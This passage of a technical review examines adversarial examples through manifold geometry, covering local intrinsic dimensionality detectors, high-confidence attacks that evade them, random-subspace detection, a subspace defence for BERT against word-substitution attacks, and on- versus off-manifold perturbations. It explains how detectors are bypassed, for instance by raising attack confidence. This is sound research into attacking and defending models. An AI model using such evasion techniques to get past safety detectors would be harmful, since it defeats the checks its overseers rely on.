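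m = ln(80/10) / ln(2/1) = 3.

For data that aren't evenly spread, let F(r) be the probability that a random data point lies within distance r of x. The local intrinsic dimensionality at distance r is

LID(r) = r·F′(r) / F(r),

the percentage by which F grows when r grows by one percent. For F(r) = c·r^m it equals m. The LID of x is the limit as r shrinks to zero.

With finite data, this limit has to be estimated. Let r₁ ≤ … ≤ r_k be the distances from x to its k nearest neighbours. The maximum-likelihood estimate is

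LID(x) ≈ −[ (1/k) Σ ln(rᵢ/r_k) ]⁻¹.

Here are three examples with k = 4.

| Distances to the four neighbours | Average of ln(rᵢ/r₄) | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | −0.592 | 1.7 |
| 3.2, 3.5, 3.8, 4 | −0.102 | 9.8 |
| 4.12, 4.47, 5, 5.66 | −0.169 | 5.9 |

The second estimate is high because the four neighbours are almost equally far away, as they would be in a high-dimensional ball, where most of the volume lies near the surface. The estimate depends only on the ratios between distances, so multiplying every distance by ten doesn't change it.

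In the third row, the neighbours are in the same positions as in the first, but the point has moved 4 units away from the surface they lie on, at right angles to it. Each distance r becomes √(r² + 16). This makes the distances more alike and more than triples the estimate, although the surface's dimension hasn't changed.

Ma and colleagues argue that adversarial examples should have high local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) because an attack can alter every coordinate, which moves the image off the data manifold into a region of much higher dimension. But they estimate LID from distances to clean images only, so the estimate describes how clean images are arranged around the adversarial one. It doesn't measure the dimension of the "adversarial subspace" in the paper's title, and a high value is equally consistent with an image that lies slightly off the manifold.

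LID can show differences between points that density measures can miss. Ma and colleagues give an example of two points that have the same number of neighbours, the same average distance to them and the same estimated density, but LIDs of 4.36 and 1.53.

### A detector with one estimate per layer

Ma and colleagues turned LID into a detector as follows.

1. Take a batch of 100 clean images that the network classifies correctly.
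2. Make an adversarial version of each, and a noisy version with a random perturbation of the same size.
3. Run all three sets through the network. At every layer, estimate each image's LID from its 20 nearest neighbours among the clean images of the batch (30 for SVHN).
4. Train a logistic regression on these estimates, one per layer, to separate the adversarial images from the clean and noisy ones.

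The noisy images served as a control, which the pixel detectors of 2016 lacked. At the last layer, noisy images had nearly the same local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) as clean ones, while adversarial images had a much higher LID. In the CIFAR-10 network, which had 26 layers by the paper's count, this separation appeared only in the fully connected layers and was clearest at the output.

These were the AUROC scores on CIFAR-10, compared with an earlier detector that combined density with the network's uncertainty.

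| Attack | LID | Density and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| One-step | 82.4% | 70.4% |
| Iterative, stops once the label changes | 82.5% | 81.3% |
| Iterative, always 50 steps | 99.8% | 98.9% |
| Saliency map | 95.9% | 88.9% |
| Carlini and Wagner | 98.9% | 93.8% |

LID also did better on every attack on MNIST and SVHN. A CIFAR-10 detector trained only on images from a one-step attack scored between 82.3% and 93.3% on the other four attacks. Ma and colleagues took this as a sign that different attacks lead to regions of similar dimension.

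The choice of 20 neighbours out of 100 images suggests another explanation. CIFAR-10 and MNIST have ten classes, so a batch contains about ten images of each, and the 20 nearest neighbours of any image must come from at least two classes. In the last layers, images of the same class form a tight cluster. A clean image therefore has about ten neighbours close by and ten much farther away, which gives a low dimension estimate. An adversarial image that has only just left its own cluster is about equally far from all its neighbours, which gives a high estimate. If this is right, the detector's success depended less on dimension than on finding images between clusters, and it should fail on adversarial images that lie well inside another class's cluster.

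Ma and colleagues also tested an adaptive attack that modified Carlini and Wagner's objective to penalize high LID in the layer before the output. When the detector used only that layer, the attack failed on 100% of MNIST images, 95.7% of CIFAR-10 images and 97.2% of SVHN images. When the detector used all layers, the attack always failed, but it still targeted LID in only one of them. Ma and colleagues left attacks with different confidence levels to future work.

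### High-confidence adversarial examples

Carlini and Wagner's attack has a setting for confidence. It minimises the perturbation's squared length plus a multiple of

max( max_{i≠t} Zᵢ − Z_t , −κ ),

where Z_t is the network's raw score for the wrong class t that the attacker wants, and the inner maximum is the best score among the other classes. With κ = 0, the attacker has nothing to gain once t has drawn level, so the image ends up just across the decision boundary. With κ = 40, the attack continues until t leads by 40. Ma and colleagues had used low-confidence examples.

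Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, re-examined nine defences from one conference, including LID, whose creators had told them that it wasn't meant as a defence. They made high-confidence adversarial examples for the classifier alone, without attacking the detector, and LID failed to detect them. They reported that accuracy fell to 5% on CIFAR-10 with changes of up to 0.031 per pixel.

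Lu, Chen and Yu (2018), in *On the Limitation of Local Intrinsic Dimensionality for Characterizing the Subspaces*, tested whether the detector had only lacked the right training examples. They trained it on the same attack and the same confidence level κ used to test it, and also trained versions on a mixture of all five confidence levels. These are their results for Carlini and Wagner's attack on CIFAR-10.

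| κ | AUROC, same κ | Detected, same κ | AUROC, mixture | Detected, mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.1% | 89.2% | 84.2% | 44.6% |
| 10 | 93.9% | 65.4% | 83.2% | 43.1% |
| 20 | 83.2% | 43.2% | 82.2% | 42.7% |
| 30 | 82.9% | 43.3% | 82.0% | 43.7% |
| 40 | 82.9% | 40.4% | 82.1% | 41.7% |

The high score holds only for κ = 0, the setting of the original test. After training on the mixture, with five times as many adversarial examples, the score was no longer high even at κ = 0. A logistic regression gives each layer's estimate one fixed weight, so it would perform poorly if only low-confidence examples had unusually high estimates. Still, an AUROC above 80% is well above chance, so LID provides some information at every confidence level.

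The decline with κ is consistent with images moving into another cluster, and so is a test that Carlini and Wagner ran on a density detector by Feinman and colleagues. The detector measures how closely training images of the predicted class surround an image in the last hidden layer. On CIFAR-10, 80% of the adversarial examples had a higher density than the originals, which means they were more typical of the wrong class than the originals were of the right one.

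Two results don't fit as well. The iterative attack that always took 50 steps pushed its images well past the boundary, yet LID detected them almost perfectly. The attack may have pushed them out the far side of the target cluster, which would also raise the estimate. Lu and colleagues found that LID missed many low-confidence examples from EAD, an attack that also penalises the sum of the absolute pixel changes. At κ = 0, LID detected 43% of them on CIFAR-10, compared with 89% for Carlini and Wagner's attack.

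Lu and colleagues also made adversarial examples on one network and tested them on a second network that had the detector. On MNIST, EAD examples with κ = 40 fooled the second network 98% of the time, and the detector caught only 31% of them. The CIFAR-10 results are weaker evidence. The detector caught just 1% of Carlini and Wagner's examples at κ = 0, but few of them needed detecting because the second network classified 96% of them correctly.

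### Random subspaces of activations

All of these detectors learn from examples of an attack, but Drenkow, Fendley and Burlina (2022), in *Attack Agnostic Detection of Adversarial Examples via Random Subspace Analysis*, use only clean images. They average the last-layer activations of each class to get a prototype μ_c. To test an image with activations z, they draw M random matrices R, each with 16 rows of independent standard normal numbers. For each R, they record the class whose projected prototype Rμ_c is nearest to Rz. They flag the image if the M recorded classes agree too rarely.

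The theoretical motive is the Johnson–Lindenstrauss lemma, which guarantees that a random projection nearly preserves the distances among a set of points if it keeps enough dimensions. Clean images should therefore keep the same nearest prototype in every subspace. Drenkow and colleagues expect adversarial images to be less consistent, because the features the attack manipulated matter more in some subspaces than in others.

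But sixteen dimensions are too few for this guarantee. The version of the lemma they cite needs 8·ln(n)/ε² dimensions to keep squared distances among n points within a factor of 1 ± ε. With ten prototypes and one image, even a loose ε of 0.5 requires 77 dimensions. In 16 dimensions, a squared distance typically changes by about a third (its relative standard deviation is √(2/16)). An image much closer to one prototype than to the rest would still be closest to it after projection, but one almost midway between two would switch between them. So the method probably detects closeness to a decision boundary, like the noise test of Yadav and colleagues. The detector also got worse with larger subspaces. On CIFAR-10 images from Carlini and Wagner's attack, the AUROC fell from 95.4% with 16 dimensions to 87.3% with 128.

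With M = 8, the random-subspace method scored between 91.5% and 97.5% on CIFAR-10 and SVHN, across six attacks and three networks. A version of LID trained only on clean images scored between 29.9% and 79.5%, mostly near 50%, so LID seems to need examples of the attack. The random-subspace method scored lower on mini-ImageNet, whose photographs are more varied, with 74% to 79% on the five attacks other than random noise. It did about as well as guessing against a one-step attack aimed at a chosen CIFAR-10 class, with 52% and 53% on two networks.

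The tests included noisy images only if the noise had changed the label, so they don't show how often the method would flag images with harmless noise. Drenkow and colleagues left adaptive attacks to future work. They hoped that a decision rule without a usable gradient would make such attacks harder, but Athalye and colleagues had already broken several defences of that kind by using a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. If the method does measure closeness to the boundary, raising κ might be enough to evade it.

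### Clean and perturbation subspaces in a language model

In *Subspace Defense*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2024) looked for similar structure in BERT, a language model they had trained to classify texts. The attacks replace words with near-synonyms or misspell them. BERT adds a special marker to each text, and the classifier uses h(x), the vector of 768 top-layer activations at that marker.

Zheng and colleagues collected these vectors for clean film reviews in a matrix H and those for the adversarial versions in a matrix H′, then computed the difference, H − H′. The singular values of a matrix measure how much its rows extend along each of its principal directions. They fell off quickly for H and H − H′, and more slowly for H′. Zheng and colleagues concluded that clean features and perturbations each lie in a low-dimensional subspace, and that the two subspaces hardly overlap. If both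 lay in the same few directions, H′, which combines them, should not have needed more directions than either.

The reasoning is plausible, but the overlap is inferred rather than measured. It can be measured directly as ‖AᵀB‖²/p (the sum of the squared entries of AᵀB, divided by p), where the columns of A and B are orthonormal bases of two p-dimensional subspaces of a d-dimensional space. This value is 1 when the subspaces coincide, 0 when they are perpendicular, and p/d on average for two random subspaces. With p = 10 and d = 768, that average is 1.3%, so random subspaces would also have "minimal overlap". An overlap well below or well above 1.3% would be more informative.

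Zheng and colleagues got more direct evidence by keeping only the part of each adversarial feature vector that lay along the first p principal directions of the clean features. The classifier stayed accurate on clean texts and resisted TextFooler, a synonym attack, better than before. Projecting onto the leading directions of the adversarial features did not help. Some attacks still succeeded after the clean projection, so part of the perturbation must act inside the clean subspace.

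They then built a trainable version of the projection into the network. On the film reviews, this network's accuracy under TextFooler was 46.3%, compared with 6.1% for ordinary training, though adversarial training contributed to the gain. None of the three attacks was adaptive. Each queries the defended model and uses its outputs to choose word changes, but doesn't favour changes that move the features within the subspace that the defence keeps. An attacker who knew the subspace could search for such changes.

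### Maps in two dimensions

Papers often show activations as a scatter plot. PCA makes one by projecting the activations orthogonally onto their first two principal components. t-SNE and UMAP, the other common methods, convert the distances between activation vectors into affinities, which are high for close neighbours. They then move the points in the plot until their affinities match the original ones as well as possible, so the result is not an orthogonal projection.

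Steinberg and Munro (2021), in *Visualizing Representations of Adversarially Perturbed Inputs*, proposed a score for such maps, POP-N ("preserving output predictions" in N dimensions). The score is the share of adversarial images whose nearest clean image on the map has the class that the network assigns to the adversarial image. They computed it for the 512 activations of a CIFAR-10 network, with 9,276 test images and three attacks.

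| Method | One-step | Iterative | Carlini and Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| UMAP | 86.2% | 99.5% | 34.7% |
| t-SNE | 85.5% | 99.5% | 21.4% |
| PCA | 29.0% | 40.6% | 19.7% |
| UMAP, fitted to clean images only | 15.9% | 13.8% | 12.0% |

With ten classes, guessing would give about 10%. Two principal components out of 512 clearly lose most of what determines the label. The fits in the first three rows included the adversarial images. More surprisingly, the score fell almost to chance in the last row, where Steinberg and Munro fitted UMAP to the clean images and placed the adversarial ones afterwards. A variant in which a neural network learns the placement still reached 81.9%, 97.7% and 26.3% under the same conditions. The position of adversarial images on a map can therefore depend on a choice unrelated to the classifier.

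Steinberg and Munro don't explain the low scores for Carlini and Wagner's attack, but suggest that the score may not suit this attack. The attack's images lie just across the decision boundary, so even in the full 512 dimensions their nearest clean neighbours may well belong to the original class. If so, even a faithful projection would get a low score. Computing the same score without projection would show how much of the loss the projection causes.

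POP-N checks only the class of one neighbour, so a map with a perfect score can still misrepresent distances. t-SNE sets a separate length scale for each point according to how crowded its surroundings are, so a tight cluster and a loose one can appear the same size, and the gaps between clusters have no fixed scale. No algorithm can preserve every distance in a flat map, because at most three points in a plane can all be the same distance from one another, while 512 dimensions allow 513. An adversarial image about equally far from ten clusters, the kind with a high LID, may have to appear next to one of them, and a reader would mistake it for a near neighbour.

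## Splitting a perturbation into parts along and off the data manifold

Ma and colleagues explained the high local dimension of adversarial images by supposing that an attack pushes an image off the data manifold. Researchers can test that idea in pixel space by splitting the perturbation into on-manifold and off-manifold parts, adding each part to the image separately, and running the classifier on both results. The projection itself is exact, but it uses an estimate of the tangent space, and most errors in that estimate make a perturbation look more off-manifold than it is.

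### Errors in the tangent space

Suppose the manifold has 25 dimensions near a CIFAR-10 image, and a perturbation is spread evenly over its 25 tangent directions. Each true direction missing from the estimate removes 4% of the perturbation's squared length from the measured on-manifold part. Each wrong direction included instead adds back only about 0.03%, as a random direction would. An estimate with 5 of the true directions and 120 wrong ones would therefore put about 77% of the squared length off the manifold, although the true share is zero. An estimate unrelated to the manifold is a random subspace, so it gives the baseline share m/d for any perturbation.

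PCA on an image's nearest neighbours finds directions from the differences between whole images. The neighbours are usually much farther from the image than the adversarial example is, so these differences cut across the manifold's curves instead of following its direction at the image. PCA on the whole dataset is more stable but gives the same directions for every image. Generative models, which are networks that turn a short code into an image, give local directions but miss any variation they can't produce.

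An autoencoder also gives local directions, but at its reconstruction of the image instead of at the original. Shamir and colleagues report an average ℓ2 distance between the two of 7.88 for CIFAR-10 and 38.76 for ImageNet, while their adversarial perturbations had average lengths of 0.30 and 0.149. The point where they took the tangent space was therefore, on average, about 26 times as far from the original image as the adversarial example was for CIFAR-10, and about 260 times as far for ImageNet. They also report a mean squared error of 0.0001 for both datasets. If that is an average over pixels, the distances would be only about 0.55 and 3.9, which are still larger than the perturbations. They trained the CIFAR-10 autoencoder only on planes and cars, and the ImageNet one only on goldfish and white sharks. The ImageNet code had 3,584 numbers, about a hundred times the usual estimates of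 that dataset's intrinsic dimension.

Approximating the curved surface with a flat one causes less error for short perturbations. If the surface curves like a sphere of radius r, a step of length t along the tangent plane ends about t²/(2r) from the surface. Taking r = 3 as an example, a step of 0.3 ends about 0.015 from the surface, or 5% of the step's length. A step of 1.87, the average length of Shamir and colleagues' on-manifold attacks on CIFAR-10, ends about 0.58 away, or 31% of its length.

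### The dimpled manifold model

Shamir and colleagues made their measurements to support an account of how training shapes the decision boundary. They compare the boundary to a thin sheet of metal. Before training, the sheet lies in an arbitrary position, above the image manifold in some places and below it in others. Training images on the wrong side of the sheet pull it towards them, while images on the right side do not move it. In what they call the clinging phase, the sheet therefore moves quickly to lie along the manifold. In the slower dimpling phase that follows, training presses shallow dents into the sheet so that each training image ends up on its correct side.

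In this model, the class scores change steeply in directions perpendicular to the manifold, because steep changes let the network separate neighbouring images with shallow dents. An adversarial perturbation is a short step perpendicular to the manifold, through the nearest dent. It looks like noise because it is at right angles to the directions that lead to images of another class. Adversarial training deepens the dents, which increases the perpendicular distance to the decision boundary but hardly changes the distance along the manifold.

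Shamir and colleagues first tested the model on artificial data. They trained one small network on points along a line in a plane, and another on points in a flat sheet inside a cube. In both cases the boundary moved close to the data within the first few epochs (passes through the training set) and later bent around the labels. The gradients at the data points ended up nearly perpendicular to the data. This is informative in so few dimensions, because a random vector would on average have half its squared length along the line and two thirds along the sheet.

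Nobody can draw the boundary of a CIFAR-10 classifier this way, so Shamir and colleagues tracked the average distance from test images to the boundary of a ResNet50, a standard image network. The distance fell during the first few epochs and then fluctuated without falling further. The clinging phase would produce such a curve, but so could a boundary that cut through the manifold at a steep angle, because it could also come close to most images. Distance doesn't show which way the boundary runs. Shamir and colleagues also point out that the boundary is already close to the images before training because the space has so many dimensions.

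### Testing each part alone

The perturbations reflect the orientation of the boundary. They were more nearly perpendicular to the estimated manifold than random vectors on CIFAR-10, but less so on MNIST and ImageNet. Shamir and colleagues also measured how much of the attack's effect the on-manifold part produces alone, defining the effect as the rise in the wrong class's score minus the change in the original class's score.

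If the perturbation follows the gradient g of a nearly linear classifier, the on-manifold part produces the fraction

g·Pδ / g·δ = ‖Pg‖²/‖g‖²

of the effect, which equals its share of the perturbation's squared length. For a random subspace, both average m/d. The third column below is calculated from the ratios that Shamir and colleagues measured.

| Dataset | Expected for a random subspace | Squared length on the manifold | Effect of the on-manifold part |
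|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 2.0% | 7.4% | 8% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4.2% | 3.2% | 4% |
| ImageNet | 2.4% | 3.3% | 2% |

On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, the on-manifold effect is about what a random subspace of the same dimension would produce, and on MNIST it is four times that. Shamir and colleagues call the effect tiny and conclude that the networks rely mainly on off-manifold directions, but these figures don't show that the networks favour those directions.

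The same applies to their restricted attacks. An attack confined to the off-manifold directions needed only 2% to 4% more distance than an unrestricted one. Excluding a random subspace of the same dimension as the tangent space would increase the distance by 1% to 2%. An attack confined to the tangent space needed 3.6, 6.2 and 5.7 times the unrestricted distance on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For a linear classifier and a random subspace, the ratios would be about 7, 4.9 and 6.5. The distance along the manifold is longer than chance predicts only on CIFAR-10, by about a quarter.

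In their image examples, the off-manifold part alone is almost enough to change the label. It falls short because their attack stops as soon as the label changes, so removing a few per cent of the attack's effect is enough to bring the image back across the boundary.

How the two parts look is harder to explain by dimension alone. When the attack made the classifier label a handwritten 8 as a 2, the on-manifold part darkened the strokes that close the 8's loops. When it made the classifier label a plane as a ship, the on-manifold part coloured the grass blue, like the sea. The off-manifold part looked like noise. Projecting any vector onto an autoencoder's tangent space will produce something image-like, because the space contains nothing else, but projecting a random vector would not be expected to open the right loops. A stricter test than a selection of examples would be to project perturbations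 aimed at several classes and ask people to guess the target class from the on-manifold part.

### Gradient leaking

In *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks via Controlling Gradient Leaking on Embedded Manifolds* (2020), Li, Cheng and colleagues proposed a similar account based on the gradient. They split the gradient into a part in the tangent space, v∥, and a part in the normal space, v⊥. They suppose that v∥ is much shorter than v⊥, and call this gradient leaking.

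Shamir and colleagues' argument for why the off-manifold part of the gradient matters holds whether or not that part is larger than expected by chance. A classifier needs some gradient along the manifold, since its output must change from one class of real images to another. Let α be the share of the gradient's squared length that lies along the manifold. If the part along the manifold, v∥, has fixed length, the whole gradient has length ‖v∥‖/√α, and for a nearly linear classifier the distance to the boundary is proportional to √α. With α = 4%, the boundary is only a fifth as far away as it would be with no gradient off the manifold. In a space with thousands of dimensions, a gradient in a random direction would already produce this effect. So Shamir and colleagues' results can be at chance level and still help to explain why adversarial examples lie so close to real images. Whether training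 adds anything to the effect of dimension remains an open question.

To measure α, Li and colleagues used the leading principal components of the dataset in place of the tangent space. The table gives the share of the gradient's squared length in the top 300 and top 800 components of CIFAR-10, which contain 96.85% and 99.40% of the images' squared length. The last column gives the average ℓ2 length of the shortest perturbations they found. DenseNet and Wide-ResNet are two standard image networks, and TRADES is a form of adversarial training.

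| CIFAR-10 network | Top 300 | Top 800 | Perturbation length |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Random vector) | 9.8% | 26.0% | |
| DenseNet | 4.0% | 27.3% | 0.090 |
| Wide-ResNet | 5.6% | 35.2% | 0.113 |
| DenseNet, trained on images projected onto the top 300 | 71.3% | 97.3% | 0.256 |
| DenseNet, TRADES | 41.6% | 63.9% | 0.664 |

Li and colleagues compare the gradients with the images, which lie almost entirely in the top components, and don't give the figures for a random vector. Less of the ordinary networks' gradients lies in the top 300 components than a random vector would have there. But the next 500 components hold 23% of DenseNet's gradient and 30% of Wide-ResNet's, against 16% of a random vector. This fits Mouton's finding that the shortest perturbations are strongest on the middle components. Whether such a gradient counts as leaking depends on whether the manifold includes those components.

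On ImageNet, by contrast, the leading components held more of the gradient than expected by chance. In four networks with ordinary training, the top 400 components held only 1.1% to 2.1% of the gradient's squared length, but they would hold 0.27% of a random vector with 150,528 coordinates. The top 6,351 components held 33% to 63%, compared with 4.2% by chance. Most directions in such a large image are probably patterns too fine for the networks to respond to, which would leave more of the gradient in the leading components. A random vector includes these fine patterns, so it is a weak comparison for large photographs.

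Li and colleagues also found that α predicts robustness across eight ImageNet networks, four of which had been built to resist attacks. The square root of the share in the top 400 components accounted for 94% of the variance in average perturbation length, compared with 32% when they used 6,351 components. The inverse of the gradient's length accounted for 90%. A high correlation is easy to obtain here because the sample is small and two adversarially trained networks lie far from most of the others.

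Training on projected images is a more direct test, because it changes the gradient's direction. It lengthened the DenseNet's shortest perturbations from 0.090 to 0.256 but raised its error on clean images from 5.9% to 11.7%. TRADES produced a smaller share in the top 300 components but perturbations more than twice as long. Its gradient was also far shorter, 0.009 compared with 0.075, so the gradient's direction is only part of what makes a network robust. The rise in the top components under TRADES supports one prediction of the dimpled manifold model, that deeper dents should turn the gradient towards the manifold.

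Shamir and colleagues' model fits less well with how the gradient changes during training. In their account, the boundary lies along the manifold by the end of the fast first phase, so the gradient should be nearly perpendicular to the manifold early on. Li and colleagues found that the share of the gradient in the top components was low before training, peaked after the first epoch, and then declined. They infer that networks learn the large-scale patterns first and later add small-scale ones that improve accuracy but reduce robustness. The two studies used different stand-ins for the manifold, and measuring the gradient against both during the same training run would show whether the results really conflict.

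### Adversarial examples on the manifold

In *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, Stutz, Hein and Schiele tested whether adversarial examples exist only off the manifold. If they did, a classifier would be safe as long as its inputs were realistic images. The tests were done partly on FONTS, a dataset whose manifold the researchers knew exactly because they had made it themselves, by randomly shifting, shearing, scaling and rotating the letters A to J from 1,000 typefaces. For a given letter and typeface, the manifold is the set of images these transformations can produce.

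To project an adversarial letter onto this manifold, they searched for the transformation that produced the closest image. As in their nearest-neighbour test, the result was almost always the original image. This projection has no estimation error, but the manifold has six degrees of freedom and the images have 784 pixels, so random noise would also have about 99% of its squared length off the manifold.

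Stutz and colleagues construct an attack that stays on the manifold. They encode an image as a code z, then search for a small change ζ that raises the classifier's loss on the decoded image dec(z + ζ). They require an on-manifold adversarial example to remain more likely to belong to its original class than to any other. Without this condition, an attack could turn a 5 into a real 6 and count as successful when the classifier stopped labeling it a 5. To enforce the condition on real datasets, they train a separate generative model for each class.

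Shamir and colleagues' tangent-space attacks had no such safeguard. One of them turned a 7 into a 9 by adding a circle at the top, and a person might well call the result a 9 too. Some of the distances reported for on-manifold attacks may therefore be distances to real members of another class.

Stutz and colleagues found on-manifold adversarial examples on every dataset they tried, though less easily than ordinary ones. The attack removed the tail of a handwritten 8 and the collar of a pullover in a clothing image. These changes were larger in pixel terms than ordinary perturbations, which explains why an unconstrained attack seldom stays on the manifold.

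Stutz and colleagues then trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images. With more training images, test error fell and on-manifold attacks succeeded less often, but the success rate of ordinary attacks hardly changed. They conclude that on-manifold adversarial examples are ordinary test errors, which a search finds more efficiently than random sampling does, and that vulnerability to off-manifold perturbations is a separate problem. Training with on-manifold adversarial examples reduced test error, most of all on FONTS with few training images. The benefit was smaller on clothing images, where the generative model was worse. Some of its "on-manifold" examples were probably unrealistic, so the network learned less from them about real images.

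Xiao, Yang and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to larger datasets in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness Against On-manifold Adversarial Examples*. They trained networks on clean images, on PGD examples, on examples made by running PGD in the latent space of a generative model, or on both kinds of adversarial example. These are the networks' accuracies on CIFAR-10.

| Training | Clean images | PGD in pixels | PGD in the code |
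|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 91.80% | 5.39% | 3.41% |
| Adversarial, pixels | 80.72% | 50.18% | 8.51% |
| Adversarial, code | 78.93% | 3.21% | 26.66% |
| Adversarial, both | 79.21% | 49.77% | 28.54% |

Robustness to one kind of attack gave almost no protection against the other, which agrees with the view that on-manifold and off-manifold vulnerability are separate problems. The results are weaker evidence for Xiao and colleagues' claim that on-manifold attacks are more powerful. Their budget limits the change to the latent code but not to the image's pixels, and they acknowledge that the image can move a long way in pixel space. On MNIST, ordinary PGD was the stronger attack on the ordinary network, reducing its accuracy to 3.92%, compared with 10.74% for the latent-code attack.

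They also compared attacks with equal ℓ2 budgets, using principal components computed separately for each class. An attack limited to the top 500 components reduced an ordinary CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 12%, one limited to the bottom 500 reduced it to 22%, and an unrestricted attack reduced it to 5.27%. This result counts against the idea that only low-variance directions are dangerous, but it doesn't conflict with the finding that perturbations lie mostly outside the leading components. A random 500-dimensional subspace would hold 16% of the gradient's squared length, so an attack confined to it would need to move an input about 2.5 times as far as an unrestricted attack. A budget several times the length of the shortest perturbation is large enough to allow that.

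Xiao and colleagues offer a reason why adversarial training protects so poorly against on-manifold attacks. They study a simplified problem in which each class follows a normal distribution with variance λᵢ along component i, and the learner fits a normal distribution to the attacked data. With a constant L that penalises large perturbations, the fitted variance is larger than the true one by a factor of

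1/2 + 1/(Lλᵢ) + √(1/4 + 1/(Lλᵢ)).

The factor is 1.02 for Lλᵢ = 100 and 2.6 for Lλᵢ = 1, so adversarial training has its greatest effect on the directions in which the data vary least. As after whitening, a perturbation of fixed size changes a small variance proportionally more than a large one. Xiao and colleagues saw the same pattern in data from real networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10, where perturbations from adversarially trained networks increased the smallest variances, while attacks in the code increased the largest.

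### Class information in adversarial perturbations

The dimpled manifold model treats the off-manifold directions as empty space in which real images carry no information. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argue that adversarial perturbations exploit real patterns in the data. They define a feature as any function f that turns an image into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes labelled y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label,

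E[y·f(x)] ≥ ρ for some ρ > 0.

It is robust if it remains useful when an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within the budget Δ,

E[ min_{δ∈Δ} y·f(x + δ) ] ≥ γ for some γ > 0.

A useful feature that fails the second condition is called non-robust. Ordinary training optimizes only for accuracy, so it does not favor robust features over non-robust ones.

Their main experiment tests whether non-robust features are enough to learn from.

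1. Train a classifier on the original training images.
2. For each training image, choose a target class t, either at random or by a fixed rule that depends on the true class.
3. Find a small perturbation that makes the classifier label the image as t.
4. Replace the image's label with t. To a person, a perturbed dog labelled "cat" is simply a mislabelled dog.
5. Train a new network from scratch on these images, and test it on clean images with their correct labels.

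The new network classified clean images accurately, although it had seen almost no images whose visible content matched the label. The fixed-rule version is the harder test because if every dog in the training set is labelled "cat", a network that learned from visible shapes would call clean dogs cats. The new network could only get them right by learning from the perturbations. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026) repeated both versions in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* and confirmed that the networks generalise to clean images.

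Ilyas and colleagues also ran the reverse experiment, rebuilding the training images to contain mainly the features that an adversarially trained network uses. Ordinary training on these images produced a network with some robustness. In Crawford and colleagues' reproduction, a network trained this way was much less robust than an adversarially trained one, with 2.0% accuracy compared with 61.6% under changes of up to 8/255 per pixel. Crawford and colleagues attribute the gap to non-robust features that remained in the rebuilt images.

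The relabelling experiment rules out the simplest off-manifold account, in which a perturbation is arbitrary noise unrelated to the class. It doesn't show which part of the perturbation contains the class information, because Ilyas and colleagues used whole perturbations. The new network might have learned everything from the on-manifold part, even though that part is small. Repeating the experiment with only Pδ added to each image, and then with only (I − P)δ, would settle this to the extent that the estimate of the tangent space is accurate.

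Off-manifold directions can carry class information because real images lie only near the manifold, not exactly on it, and any estimate of the manifold leaves out directions in which they vary a little. Suppose one such direction has the value +0.01 for every cat and −0.01 for every dog. A network can classify perfectly with it, and an attacker can reverse the label with a step just over 0.01. An autoencoder trained to minimise pixel error would ignore that direction. Li and colleagues describe features of this kind as small-scale patterns, like textures, that networks come to rely on late in training. On this reading, non-robust features and gradient leaking are two descriptions of the same weakness.

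Shamir and colleagues explain the relabelling experiment without assuming that clean images contain such features. In an example with two classes, cats and guacamole, all clean images lie on the manifold, at height 0. The first network labels everything above its boundary "cat", and the boundary passes below the cats at −ε and above the guacamole at +ε. The attack moves each cat down to −2ε and each guacamole up to +2ε, and the experimenters swap the labels. The second network must place its boundary below the raised guacamole images, which are now labelled "cat", and above the lowered cats. If it leaves the same gap ε, its boundary passes at +ε near the guacamole and −ε near the cats, just as the first network's does. The second network therefore labels clean cats correctly.

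The explanation works for two classes that the experimenters swap. Shamir and colleagues drew no equivalent for ten classes with random targets, which would need several boundaries and a different "up" for each. The explanation also requires independently trained networks to learn boundaries at similar heights, and Shamir and colleagues list the transfer of adversarial examples between networks as an unsolved problem for their model. They regard the two explanations as complementary, but these predict different results when low-variance detail is removed from clean test images. The second network's accuracy should fall sharply if clean images contain non-robust features, but should hardly change if clean images all have height 0, because there would be nothing to remove.

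Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that some adversarial examples don't use non-robust features, and they cite a construction by Nakkiran that avoids them. Crawford and colleagues call such cases adversarial bugs, blind spots of one particular trained network. To identify bugs, they train four more copies of the attacked network from different random starting points and compare the copies' average output on the clean and adversarial images. They divide the difference by the typical difference between clean images of the two classes. A value near 1 means the perturbation changed the class for the copies too, and a value near 0 indicates a bug.

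Crawford and colleagues designed adversarial images not to transfer to other copies of the network. A network trained on these images after they were relabelled did not learn to classify clean images. After random cropping, flipping, small rotations and colour changes, 86% of the images went back to their correct label, whereas 95% of ordinary PGD examples kept the wrong one. On CIFAR-10, a sizeable share of the examples made with very small perturbation budgets were bugs, while larger budgets produced mostly examples that changed features shared by all the copies.

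Many projection studies, including those of Shamir and colleagues and Li and colleagues, measure the shortest perturbations an attack can find. These may well include both bugs and perturbations that carry class information, and the two kinds could point in different directions relative to the manifold. Sorting perturbations by whether they transfer, before projecting them, would show whether the off-manifold share differs between those that transfer and those that don't.

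## Why training leaves directions outside the data unconstrained

Measurements by Shamir and colleagues showed that the off-manifold share of a perturbation is mostly what would be expected by chance. But chance doesn't explain why a classifier's output changes at all when an input moves in directions in which the training images never differed. For fully connected networks, the formula for a gradient step partly explains this.

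### What a gradient step can change

Take a network with one hidden layer,

N(x) = Σ uᵢ σ(wᵢ·x),

where σ(z) = max(z, 0) is the ReLU function, wᵢ holds the weights that connect the input to hidden unit i, and uᵢ is that unit's weight in the output. The sign of N(x) gives the class, y = +1 or y = −1. For a training input x and a loss L(yN(x)), the gradient with respect to wᵢ is

L′(yN(x)) · y · uᵢ · σ′(wᵢ·x) · x.

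Everything before the final x is a single number, so each training example moves wᵢ by a multiple of x. If all training inputs lie in a subspace V, the total change to wᵢ also lies in V. Training therefore changes only Pwᵢ, where P is the projection onto V, and leaves the residual (I − P)wᵢ at its random starting value.

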